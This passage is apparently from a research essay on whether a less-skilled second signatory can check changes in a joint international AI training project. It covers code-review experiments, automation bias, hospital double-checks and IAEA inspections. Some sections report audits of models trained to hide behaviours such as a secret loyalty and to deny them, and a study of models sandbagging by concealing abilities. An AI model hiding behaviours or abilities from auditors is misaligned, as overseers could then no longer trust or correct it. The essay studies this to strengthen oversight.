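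Most of this evidence helps a novice find out whether an expert knows her subject, which the second signatory seldom doubts. He wants to know whether she is telling him everything, and the only item on Goldman's list that helps much with that is her interests. Judging the engineer may protect State B from an incompetent proposer, but it is a poor substitute for judging the change she proposes.

### Experiments on code review

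Programmers review each other's changes every day, so researchers can plant a fault in a change and count how many reviewers notice it. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that OWASP, a software-security organisation, considers security review probably the most effective technique for finding security bugs early. The experiments show how much its effectiveness depends on what the reviewer is thinking about.

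In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a code change with two security flaws: an error message that revealed private data, and the use of MD5, an old method of scrambling passwords that attackers can now break quickly. Thirty-three reviewers received no special instructions. The other 117 knew the researchers were interested in security, and 76 of them also had a checklist.

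An earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), had 146 participants. Of these, 80 reviewed a change with SQL injection, a textbook flaw, and 66 reviewed one with a less familiar flaw, an unchecked quantity. Both flaws have the same root cause: the program doesn't check what the user enters. The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the change contained one, and let them look again.

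| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted flaw | Found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 33 without special instructions | Revealing error message | 1 (3%) |
| 2022 | 33 without special instructions | MD5 | 7 (21%) |
| 2022 | 117 told to look for security problems | Revealing error message | 54 (46%) |
| 2022 | 117 told to look for security problems | MD5 | 73 (62%) |
| 2021 | 80 before any warning | SQL injection | 52 (65%) |
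| 2021 | 66 before any warning | Unchecked quantity | 14 (21%) |
| 2021 | 28 who had missed it, after a warning | SQL injection | 13 (46%) |
| 2021 | 52 who had missed it, after a warning | Unchecked quantity | 7 (13%) |

In the 2022 study, a one-sentence instruction made a very large difference. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement, even one written specifically for the change under review. But the 2021 results show that a warning can't replace familiarity. Of the 66 people who reviewed the code with the unchecked quantity, 45 still hadn't found it after learning that the code contained a vulnerability.

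Neither experiment found a significant effect of years of professional experience. In the 2021 experiment, people who had reviewed code more often in the past year did better, as did people who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing code. The reviewers' comments on their own performance suggest why seniority mattered so little. The only uninstructed reviewer to notice the revealing error message worked at a bank that emailed warnings about this kind of mistake. Many who missed MD5 said they lacked the relevant knowledge.

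The two experiments suggest that premise 3 is too general. A reviewer apparently needs to know about the particular kind of fault, and a junior engineer who has read an email about it may know more than a senior one who hasn't. Experience may still help, since samples of this size could miss a moderate effect and the participants were volunteers with little at stake. Neither experiment compared reviewers with the person who had written the code, which is the comparison in premise 3.

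The experiments also can't supply *a*, because every change contained a flaw, and a project needs both *a* and *b*. If missing a flaw counts as signing the change, *b* for the unchecked quantity was 0.79 before the warning and 0.68 after it. Reviewers who look harder for faults may also object more often to sound code, which would make their extra detections worth less than they seem.

Checking work in a joint project would be harder in at least one respect. The planted flaws belonged to published categories, so a reviewer could have known what correct code looks like, but no such catalogue covers everything a new scoring model might do. AI reviewers have a similar weakness. In a very small test reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), they found anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on how much background knowledge the code left unstated.

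### Searching a trained model for hidden behaviour

A reviewer can look for flaws in a program by reading its code, but nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its billions of weights. An engineer who has to approve a checkpoint must therefore question the model or examine its internal activity. Researchers call the search for hidden or unintended behaviour alignment auditing. In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues ran a blinded auditing game, in which the investigators did not know what the trainers had done to the model.

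*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended that work to a much larger set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to when asked. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, and others appear only in particular contexts. One was a secret geopolitical loyalty, which is close to what partners in a joint project have most reason to fear.

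The investigator was an AI system, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. After examining a model, it could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best extra tool, which used another AI model to write many different openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internals helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best methods of questioning it from outside. So a treaty clause giving State B full access to the weights would not make up for a lack of skill in using them.

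Success also varied a great deal with the behaviour. By chatting, the investigator identified one behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read conversations that a separate auditing program had collected, it found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. A signatory who relies on a single method may therefore be good at catching one kind of tampering but approve nearly all of another.

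Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up relevant evidence without helping the investigator. Sometimes the investigator underused the tool, and sometimes it failed to form the right hypothesis from evidence it already had. The investigator also had trouble separating useful evidence from noise. These are failures of judgement, so they support premise 3. But a human investigator might fail differently from Claude Haiku 4.5. And because every model in the set was hiding something, the success rates don't measure how often an investigator would wrongly accuse a model that wasn't.

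Some tampering may escape reviewers of any skill. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a specialist team tried to identify which of five models were concealing abilities. The team classified one correctly after 160 person-hours and two after another 80. This limits what any second signature can do, but it doesn't help the sceptics much, because State B loses by sending a weaker engineer only when the best available expert would have caught the change.

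AI researchers study a related gap under the name scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. In one approach, called debate, two strong systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. Like Goldman's novice, the judge can see which side leaves objections unanswered. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, credit experiments by Kenton and colleagues in 2024 with progress in limited scenarios, but as of October 2026 they find no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such methods in production. A joint project would therefore have no established practice to copy, and to use debate it would have to find somebody to argue against the proposer.

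### Sorting the signing points

The five signing points differ in how much skill they take to check. The second signatory can check the release of the weights mechanically, by comparing fingerprints. A competent engineer without frontier experience can do most of the checking on training code, and on the choice of a checkpoint if the partners have agreed in advance how to choose. Checking the data mix and the reward settings takes frontier experience, because the engineer mainly has to judge what they will teach the model.

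Even so, every signing point includes some work that a less skilled person can do:

| Signing point | Mechanical check | Competent engineer | Frontier experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mix | The files match the list of sources | Samples from each source fit their description | What the model will learn from the mix |
| Training code | The filed program is the one that ran | The program does what the note claims | Whether a small numerical change affects what the model learns |
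| Reward settings | The settings in use match the approved ones | The rules score sample answers as the partners intended | What the model will do to earn a higher score |
| Choice of checkpoint | The reported scores match the logs | Repeated tests give the same winner | Whether the tests could reveal a hidden habit |
| Release of weights | The fingerprints match | Nothing further | Nothing further |

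The sorting is a judgement, which a project could correct by planting faults of each kind and seeing who finds them. It also assumes that the mechanical checks run on equipment State B can trust. If State A's engineers wrote the program that computes the fingerprints, a match would prove very little.

The data filter from State A shows how the three kinds of work fit together. It would pass every mechanical check even though it discards the 4,000 reports of security flaws.

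A competent engineer could improve on reading twenty discarded examples by drawing them only from those the old filter would have kept, and by reading more of them. Suppose the old filter kept 1.4 million of the two million candidates, including all 4,500 reports of security flaws in the pool. The new filter keeps 1.2 million, all of them also kept by the old one. If he draws twenty examples at random from all 800,000 that the new filter discards, his chance of seeing at least one security report is only about 10%. If he draws them from the 200,000 that the old filter would have kept, the chance rises to 33%. With 150 examples from that group, it is 95%.

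The second signatory needs no experience of frontier training to think of looking at what changed. But if he read 150 of the removed examples, about three would be security reports and most of the rest would be careless answers. He would have to realise that those three were good answers and that losing them mattered.

He could also count how many examples on each subject the new filter removes. It removes about 14% of what the old one kept overall, but 89% of the security reports. That difference would be obvious in a table if his categories were narrow enough. If he uses a broad category such as "computer security", with 60,000 examples, the loss is about 20%, which is somewhat above average but could easily result from an honest improvement to the filter.

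Frontier experience would help him choose the right category. An engineer who had once seen a scoring model mark down answers containing warnings would ask for the narrow count at once. But she could also write the question down for a less experienced colleague to ask about every later filter. The 2022 code-review experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, because reviewers found far more flaws when they knew what kind to look for. The project would need an expert to write the questions, but not necessarily for every signature. A saboteur who had read the questions would look for an effect they didn't cover, so someone would have to keep adding new ones.

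### When neither engineer wrote the change

Premise 3 compares the second signatory with a proposer who understands her own change, which is no longer a safe assumption at the leading laboratories. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, which it defines as completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of this requires the person to understand the output.

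Some researchers admit they have stopped following the details. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they have no idea why. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library impaired developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code.

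A hypothetical case in the same paper shows how this could affect the choice of a checkpoint. A team has built a program, about 70% of it written by AI, that scores trained models and automatically promotes the best checkpoint. When asked about training runs that stop early, the team's leader says the program excludes them from the ranking. The code actually fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model could rank first based partly on tests that were never run on it. Colleagues had reviewed every change to the program. A proposer in the leader's position would unknowingly give the second signatory a false explanation.

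Bodkin and colleagues examined whether human review is keeping up in open-source AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026, across 2,135 repositories (project folders) from 224 organisations. About 80% of the changes with no detectable AI involvement received a formal review from another person in both periods. But human reviewers' comments per 1,000 changed lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level for these changes, and to 36% of that level for changes with detectable AI involvement.

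A joint project that recorded only whether a review had taken place would have detected almost no change. The pattern is what one would expect if reviewers kept approving changes while reading them less closely, but it doesn't prove that they did. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code by the second quarter of 2026. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on about 2.83 times as much code, the number of comments per unit of code would fall to 35% of its earlier level. That is close to the measured figure, but the two measurements cover different groups of people, so the match may be a coincidence. The code may also contain fewer obvious errors to comment on.

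Another reason for caution is that the researchers could detect AI involvement in only 17% of recent changes. That figure is a minimum, so their "non-AI" group probably includes a good deal of AI-written code. Open-source projects also differ from the closed laboratories that a joint project would resemble. The sharpest contrast was among 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk. Even in early 2024, only about half of their changes had any human review. That share later fell below 30%, or to about 40% among repositories that stayed active throughout.

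If proposers understand less of what they submit, the expertise gap could narrow without State B's engineers learning anything. The second signatory would then meet premise 3's standard more easily, but the model would be no safer, because neither person signing the change would understand it. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question engineers about their own work, which would test the proposer as well as the signatory.

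AI-written code would also make tampering harder to punish. The engineer who submitted the filter could already claim that she hadn't noticed its side effect. That claim would be more believable if an AI system had written the filter from a one-line request. Investigators would then need the request and the system's logs to show that she had asked for the fault.

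## Why a second signatory stops checking

The engineer from State B could have exposed the faulty filter with a table of what it removed, grouped by narrow subject. But he would have had to make such a table and read it carefully for every similar change, when nearly all changes turn out to be fine. The sceptics' argument is about what a weaker signatory is able to check, but even one who is able to check a change may not do it.

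Suppose that a signatory properly examines a share *c* of the changes he receives, and that he notices tampering with probability *s* when he does. If he signs everything else, the chance that he signs a tampered change is

*b* = 1 − *cs*

State B could send a better engineer and get less protection if that engineer examines fewer changes. For example, an expert who would notice 90% of tampering in the changes he examines, but examines only one in five, would sign 82% of tampered changes. A much weaker engineer who would notice 30% but examines nine in ten would sign 73%. These figures are invented, and they assume that a saboteur can't predict which changes each engineer will examine.

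### Four ways to sign without looking

Psychologists distinguish several reasons why people stop checking. Four of them matter here:

| Reason | Cause | Sign | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | The signatory thinks the proposer knows more | He questions senior engineers less than junior ones | Hiding the proposer's name, or recording his own view before he reads hers |
| Automation complacency | A machine has worked well for a long time | He looks at its logs less and less often | Fewer competing tasks, and reminders of past failures |
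| Automation bias | A machine's answer is easier to use than the evidence behind it | He misses what the machine misses and repeats its errors | Looking at the evidence first, and learning about these errors |
| Social loafing | Someone else shares the responsibility | He does less than he would alone | Feedback on his own performance |

Any of the four could explain why the engineer signed off on the filter. He may have thought that a colleague who has trained three frontier models must be right (deference). He may have stopped opening the logs of a test system that hadn't failed in a year (complacency). He may have taken the lack of a warning from an AI reviewer as proof that nothing was wrong (automation bias). Or he may have assumed that the proposer had already checked her own work and that others would test the model later (social loafing).

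A laboratory experiment could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. If the signatory finds more faults when he doesn't know who proposed a change, he was probably deferring. If he finds more with the AI reviewer switched off, he was relying on it too much. If he finds more when he believes nobody else will look, he was loafing. Knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy. Hiding the proposer's name, for example, wouldn't help with a signatory who relies too much on the AI reviewer.

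Complacency and automation bias are the hardest to tell apart. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) treats complacency as poor monitoring that people learn from working with a reliable machine. On this account, poor monitoring can then lead them to miss the machine's failures or follow its mistakes, so complacency often leads to automation bias.

### Relying on an aid

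Software helps to check changes in any modern laboratory. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how this kind of help affects the people who receive it. In her first study, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

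The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six false instructions, which the instruments contradicted. On average the students followed 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of the events, compared with 84% for the others. A laboratory that judged a review tool by its users' average accuracy would therefore have good reason to adopt it, and might not notice that the users had become much worse at finding what the tool missed. The tool may still be a net benefit if the faults are honest mistakes. But a saboteur can test her change against the same tool and submit it only if the tool finds nothing.

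The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated how many events it announced (about 81%, when the true figure was 94%). Suspicion seems to have helped a little, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, while those who felt that it took responsibility off them made more. The students with the aid didn't use the attention they saved to follow the target more accurately, and they reported making as much effort as those without it. An engineer from State B could therefore sincerely say that he doubts State A's tools and works hard, but still defer to the tools.

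Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a test drive by Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, shortly before the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot in 2016. He wrote that he had become so comfortable with the system that he drove past his exits, "immersed in emails or calls". He presumably knew more about its limits than most users did. If experts also stop checking, sending a better engineer would raise *s* but might leave *c* as low as before.

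A whole organisation can have the same bias. Kahn and colleagues recount how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches. Those who relied on the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had been stealing than that the system was wrong. A second signatory who objects to a change that has passed every automated test would similarly have to persuade the rest of the laboratory as well as himself.

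### Two people on the same task

In Skitka's second study, having a second person made no significant difference to how many events were missed when the aid didn't announce them. In the study, 48 students worked alone and another 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, a pilot operated the controls and a co-pilot helped to watch for events while also working through a list of 75 multiplication problems. The crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events.

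This is surprising because two independent observers should do much better than one. If each missed 31% of the events (1.85 out of 6), both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, so the pair would miss only about 0.6 of the six.

Skitka also varied the crews' training. She told some crews that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group learned about the two kinds of error people make with automated aids and how to avoid them. This group followed fewer false instructions, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 for crews told only that they could verify, but the training didn't reduce the number of events they missed. Telling crews that they must verify had no significant effect on either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen. A treaty clause saying that the second signatory "shall verify"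 each change would resemble these two measures.

Her study can't show why the second person added so little, because she didn't record how closely each person was watching. The co-pilots may have loafed, or the multiplication may have kept them too busy. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey did record how much their participants checked. The 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, and one of the three tasks was to check an automated system by clicking on its raw data. Some did all three tasks alone, and others believed a partner at the next workstation shared the checking.

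Over 144 trials, people working alone made an average of 112 full checks, compared with 85 for each person with a partner. The gap widened as the session went on. The two groups reported similar motivation afterwards, so asking a signatory whether he still takes the job seriously may not reveal a problem.

Together, the two partners checked 125 trials, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone. But with so few participants, a real gain of that size could easily fail to reach significance. Two people working independently, each as hard as the solo participants, would have checked about 137 trials. So sharing the task probably helped, but loafing removed about half of the expected gain.

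Adding more signatures could make matters worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which each extra person makes everybody's work about 15% less reliable. Two or three people are then still better than one, but a large enough crew is worse than a single person. On Sagan's assumptions, a joint project with ten members would protect the model better by naming one second signatory and making clear that nobody else is checking for him than by having every state sign every change so that no government feels left out.

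Cymek tested a remedy in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants again monitored an automated system alongside other tasks, some alone and some with a partner. Of those with partners, one group believed only the team's result would count, and the other expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment.

Participants who expected feedback only on the team's result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined performance was no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone, so adding a second person helped. They hadn't yet received any feedback, so it can't have taught them to check better. They probably tried harder because they knew someone would look at their own results.

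### Checking after someone else

Unlike people who monitor a system together, a second signatory receives a change that the proposer has already prepared and approved. In 2022, Cymek and Manzey studied checks made in sequence, again in a simulated chemical plant. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises the results. When the second inspectors couldn't see the first inspector's decisions, neither person loafed. When the second inspectors could see the decisions of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less and found fewer defects. They didn't put the saved effort into the other task that was theirs alone. Pairs in both versions still found more defects than people working alone.

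Cymek then tested whether this would also happen when people had nothing else to do. Her participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, among harmless letter Fs. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspectors didn't see the first inspectors' marks. A person working alone found about 40% of the targets, and a pair found 71%, slightly more than the 65% she would have expected from two people working independently.

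In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were always correct for the first three quarters of the session, then stopped, although targets kept appearing. The second inspectors spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. In the last quarter, they found 3.05 of the nine unmarked targets, compared with 3.21 for people working alone. Neither difference from working alone was significant, so Cymek concluded that the second inspectors had not loafed.

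The contrast between her studies suggests that seeing someone else's verdict does most harm when the checker is busy, although the experiments also differed in other ways. If so, a joint project should not expect its second signatories to review changes between other jobs. It could also help if they formed a view before seeing the proposer's. The engineer from State B can't assess a filter without seeing it, but he could count what it removes and write down anything odd before he reads the proposer's note or her test results. The evidence for forming a view first comes mainly from the 2022 study, in which the inspectors were busy. In the mammogram task, pairs found about 70% of the targets in the last quarter when the second inspector couldn't see the first's marks, and 67% when he or she could.

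The second inspectors also raised far fewer false alarms, 0.42 each over the session, compared with 1.58 for people working alone. They may have become reluctant to mark anything their partner had passed. In a joint project, this reluctance would reduce delays because the second signatory would refuse fewer sound changes, but it could also make him ignore a faint sign of tampering.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a person is really checking. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with its findings marked in red. The robot's marks were correct until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five defects.

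People working alone found 4.2 of these five defects on average. People working after the robot found 3.3, so they missed about twice as many. Yet they had uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, taken their time and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and her co-authors think that these participants moved the mouse as thoroughly as before but paid less attention to what they saw. Even if a joint project logged every file that the second signatory opened and every minute he spent on it, nobody could tell from the log whether he was thinking about the change.

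### Double-checks in hospitals

Many hospitals have long required a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, and both nurses to sign that they did so. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of how well this works. It cites earlier observational research in which nurses carried out the required check for anywhere from about 50% to almost 100% of doses.

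Even these figures may make the practice look better than it is, because researchers often count a check as done if someone has documented it. Zhao and colleagues report that only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer, and these "primed" checks brought no significant benefit. The second signature in a joint project would normally be a primed check too, since the proposer's note explains what the change does and why it is safe.

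Nurses often had practical reasons for skipping or rushing a check, such as interruptions, crowded medicine rooms and shifts with no second nurse available. Some also chose to skip a check because it seemed unimportant or because they were confident in a colleague. Trusting a colleague is reasonable in any single case, because the colleague is usually right, but a saboteur would benefit from that trust.

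The evidence that double-checking reduces errors is mixed. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two, though the original researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of missed doses by 30%. If the patients and wards were otherwise comparable, the second nurse prevented a little under a third of errors in both cases, which would put *b* at about 0.7.

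That much protection would be useful, but expecting it may be too optimistic. A 2020 review, which Zhao and colleagues discuss, identified only three good-quality studies. One found that double-checking was associated with fewer errors, one found no such association, and one measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of this research tested concealed tampering, which is harder to catch than a colleague's accidental mistake.

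Simulations show more directly how a check can fail. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a hospital exercise in giving strong painkillers safely, which contained eight errors and hazards. Participants identified or avoided a median of six on their own, but performed a median of only one of the seven items in the joint double-check procedure. Only 48% checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any of the other items.

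*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could have stopped before the drug reached the simulated patient, but none were stopped. In 14 of them, two nurses checked the incorrect step together and did not notice the mistake. An emergency leaves little time for thought, so these results probably overstate how often double-checks fail in calmer settings. But a training run with thousands of reserved chips also puts pressure on the person who could stop it.

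Hospitals disagree about how many medicines need a second check. Zhao and colleagues recommend concentrating on the riskier situations. Requiring two signatures at only a few points in a training pipeline follows the same reasoning. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, might seem to contradict this recommendation. It found that units which double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs.

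The survey can't establish that selective checking caused the errors. A unit may have introduced selective checking because it already had a problem with errors, or it may be better at reporting mistakes. Units with no second check also did not differ significantly from those that checked everything, which is hard to explain if checking more drugs reduced errors. The survey is therefore weak evidence against concentrating checks on a few important changes.

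### Faults that almost never occur

Tampering would probably be much rarer than a medication error. If 1 important change in 1,000 has been tampered with and the second signatory reviews 40 a month, he will see a tampered change about once every two years. Many signatories would leave the job without ever seeing one.

Laboratory research suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Cymek calls this the low-prevalence effect and notes that it is a concern in breast-cancer screening, where doctors find only three to five cancers per 1,000 cases. Inspectors working alone in her experiments missed more than half of the targets, even though one image in ten contained one. But she put them under time pressure and didn't vary how common the targets were, so her experiments can't show how much rarity contributed to the misses.

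A second signatory's own experience would also lead him to check less. Whenever he checks thoroughly and finds nothing, he learns that a quicker check would have had the same result. Refusing changes would seem to confirm this, since most refusals by even a good signatory are mistaken and end with an embarrassed apology to the proposer.

Honest mistakes are more common than sabotage and could help the second signatory stay alert. If he finds a mislabelled data source every few weeks, he has some evidence that checking is worthwhile. But he may become skilled at finding mislabelled sources rather than the kind of change a saboteur would make. Airports deal with this by adding fake weapons to some of the X-ray images their screeners see, and a joint project could plant faults for the same purpose.

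Rotating the engineers, as the IAEA recommends for nuclear sites, would make it harder for two people to grow complacent through friendship. A new signatory might also start out more alert, but tampering would be as rare as before, and he would soon stop checking after seeing a long series of harmless changes.

### Partners with unequal skill

Most of these experiments paired people of similar skill, or paired a person with a machine, so they don't show how much less a second signatory would check when he knows less than the proposer. Many also gave the participants an easy way to find out the truth. Skitka's students could look at gauges they knew were always right, but the engineer from State B has no gauge that shows whether a filter is safe. If he relies on the proposer, he may be making a sensible decision about something he can't judge, and urging him to try harder won't help much.

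The experiments also differ from a joint project in other ways. The participants were mostly students who worked with strangers for about an hour. In several experiments the partner's work was staged, and no participant had a partner who was trying to deceive them. A joint project would last for years, which gives complacency more time to develop. But an engineer whose government distrusts State A has more reason to be careful than a student in a laboratory does. There is no good evidence about which effect would be stronger.

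A few studies come closer to the problem of unequal skill. In an experiment Cymek describes, people checked a document for errors after someone else had already done so. The second person spent less time on the document and missed more errors if the first had been highly reliable, but not if the first had been less reliable. This suggests that an expertise gap could weaken the check in two ways, since the weaker signatory is less able to find faults and the stronger proposer gives him less reason to look for them.

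Another experiment in Cymek's account tested the effect of reputation alone. Some inspectors looking for flaws in images of a copper component believed that their colleague was highly experienced. Others knew only that they had a colleague. The two groups found about the same number of flaws. But in both groups, the colleague, who inspected first, had found only 66% of the flaws, and the second inspectors could see what the colleague had missed. Their experience of the colleague's work apparently mattered more than the colleague's reputation.

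If this holds for engineers, a second signatory might check more carefully after seeing some of the proposer's ordinary mistakes. A joint laboratory could give each new signatory a file of faults that State A's engineers have made and later corrected. This would take few resources, and State A could hardly call it an accusation of bad faith. But the best proposers would have the fewest faults to list, and nobody appears to have tested the idea between engineers.

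Deference to seniors can also stop people from acting on what they have noticed. According to Zhao and colleagues, junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation. Cymek also cites interview studies that report a tendency to defer to authority during double-checks. These accounts make deference plausible but don't measure how often it lets an error through.

A junior who notices a fault and keeps quiet has both examined the change and understood it. The formula therefore needs another term, *r*, for the chance that a signatory refuses a change after noticing that something is wrong:

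*b* = 1 − *csr*

If the second signatory examines 80% of changes, notices half of the tampering in them, and speaks up about half of what he notices, he still signs 80% of tampered changes. More training in machine learning would not make him more willing to speak up. Letting him send his objection to State B's own representative before he discusses it with the proposer might, because he would no longer have to contradict a more senior engineer to her face.

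### Making the signatory answerable

A defender of two-person control can reply that people loaf when nobody will hold them responsible, so a project should make each signatory answerable for his own signatures. The best support for this is *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, where expecting individual feedback was enough to remove the loss. There is weaker evidence in the mammogram study, where the first inspectors, who knew their partner would see their marks, spent longer on each image than people working alone, although the difference just missed significance.

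The hospital evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Zhao and colleagues found that nurses followed double-checking rules more often after measures such as education, visual reminders, regular feedback, and audits based on barcode records. But few studies evaluated these measures, and their results were inconsistent. An audit can also show that two nurses scanned a medicine, but not that the second one thought about it. The circuit-board experiment suggests this is a serious limitation, since people can keep up every visible sign of effort and still miss more.

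Being formally responsible for a check is also different from expecting somebody to review it. Skitka's crews did no better when she told them they must verify, but participants in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* did better when they thought somebody would examine their individual results. NIST expects both approvers to be accountable for a change, but that accountability would have little effect if nobody examined how well they had checked.

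Such an examination needs someone who knows the right answer. The researchers knew about every failure because they had planted it. In a joint project, only the saboteur knows which of last year's changes were tampered with, so State B can't tell its engineer how many he missed. It could have experts re-examine a sample of his signatures, or plant faults and count how many he finds. Otherwise, he would answer only for tampering that happened to come to light, perhaps years later and after he had changed jobs.

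Accountability also helps skilled signatories more than unskilled ones, because effort and skill multiply. Take a signatory who examines 30% of changes and always refuses when he notices tampering. If he would notice 60% of it, persuading him to examine every change cuts *b* from 0.82 to 0.40. If he would notice only 5%, the same increase in effort cuts *b* from 0.985 to 0.95. The sceptics would be right that accountability can't make a signature useful when the signatory has almost no chance of recognising tampering. But a project shouldn't spend everything on skill either. If it trains its second signatories to recognise 60% of tampering but lets them examine only 30% of changes, they will still sign 82% of the tampered ones.

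State B would also need to give its engineer credit for the faults he finds and not hold his mistaken refusals against him. If his superiors judge him by how many days he delays a training run, or by how many of his refusals prove mistaken, he will learn to sign rather than refuse.

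## Inspector competence in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA sends inspectors to verify that states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, work known as safeguards. It has done this for more than 60 years, and plant operators usually know their plants far better than the inspectors do. Its record is therefore a good test of premise 4 of the sceptics' argument, that the weaker state can neither acquire nor borrow the skill it needs in time.

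### What inspectors verify

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and accept inspections. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that inspectors count containers of uranium or plutonium, measure the weight and enrichment of the contents, and compare the results with the operator's records. (Enrichment is the share of uranium-235 in uranium, which must be high for a bomb.) Inspectors also install cameras and seals, and collect samples that laboratories check for traces of undeclared work.

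The operator's engineers work at the plant every day and may have helped to design it, while the inspectors visit only occasionally. In 2024, IAEA staff carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of little more than two per site.

Inspectors can manage with less knowledge than the operator because the agency has turned much of the job into measurement. It aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which it sets at 8 kg for plutonium. Suppose a store holds 400 sealed containers, and a state would have to empty at least 8 to obtain that much. An inspector who measures 100 containers at random has a 75% chance of missing any particular empty one. Her chance of missing all eight is about 0.75⁸, or 10%, so she would detect the theft about 90% of the time without knowing how the plant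 works.

She can also check whether the plant's totals add up:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and ends with 519 kg, then 1 kg is unaccounted for. Small discrepancies are normal because no measurement is exact, but they become a serious problem at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its figures could be wrong by 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. So inspectors need some judgement even for declared material, and much more to find material that a state has never declared.

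### Iraq in 1991

Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, to check the fuel for its research reactors, and they found it where Iraq said it was. Iraq was also secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors did not enter those buildings because their routine rights covered only declared material and agreed points in declared facilities. The agency could in principle request a special inspection elsewhere, but it did not do so in Iraq.

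After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. In June 1991, Iraqi guards kept a team out of a military site and fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed lorries leaving with large equipment, which turned out to be calutron parts. A calutron sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so the two kinds of atom land in different places. The United States used calutrons at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned them for cheaper methods.

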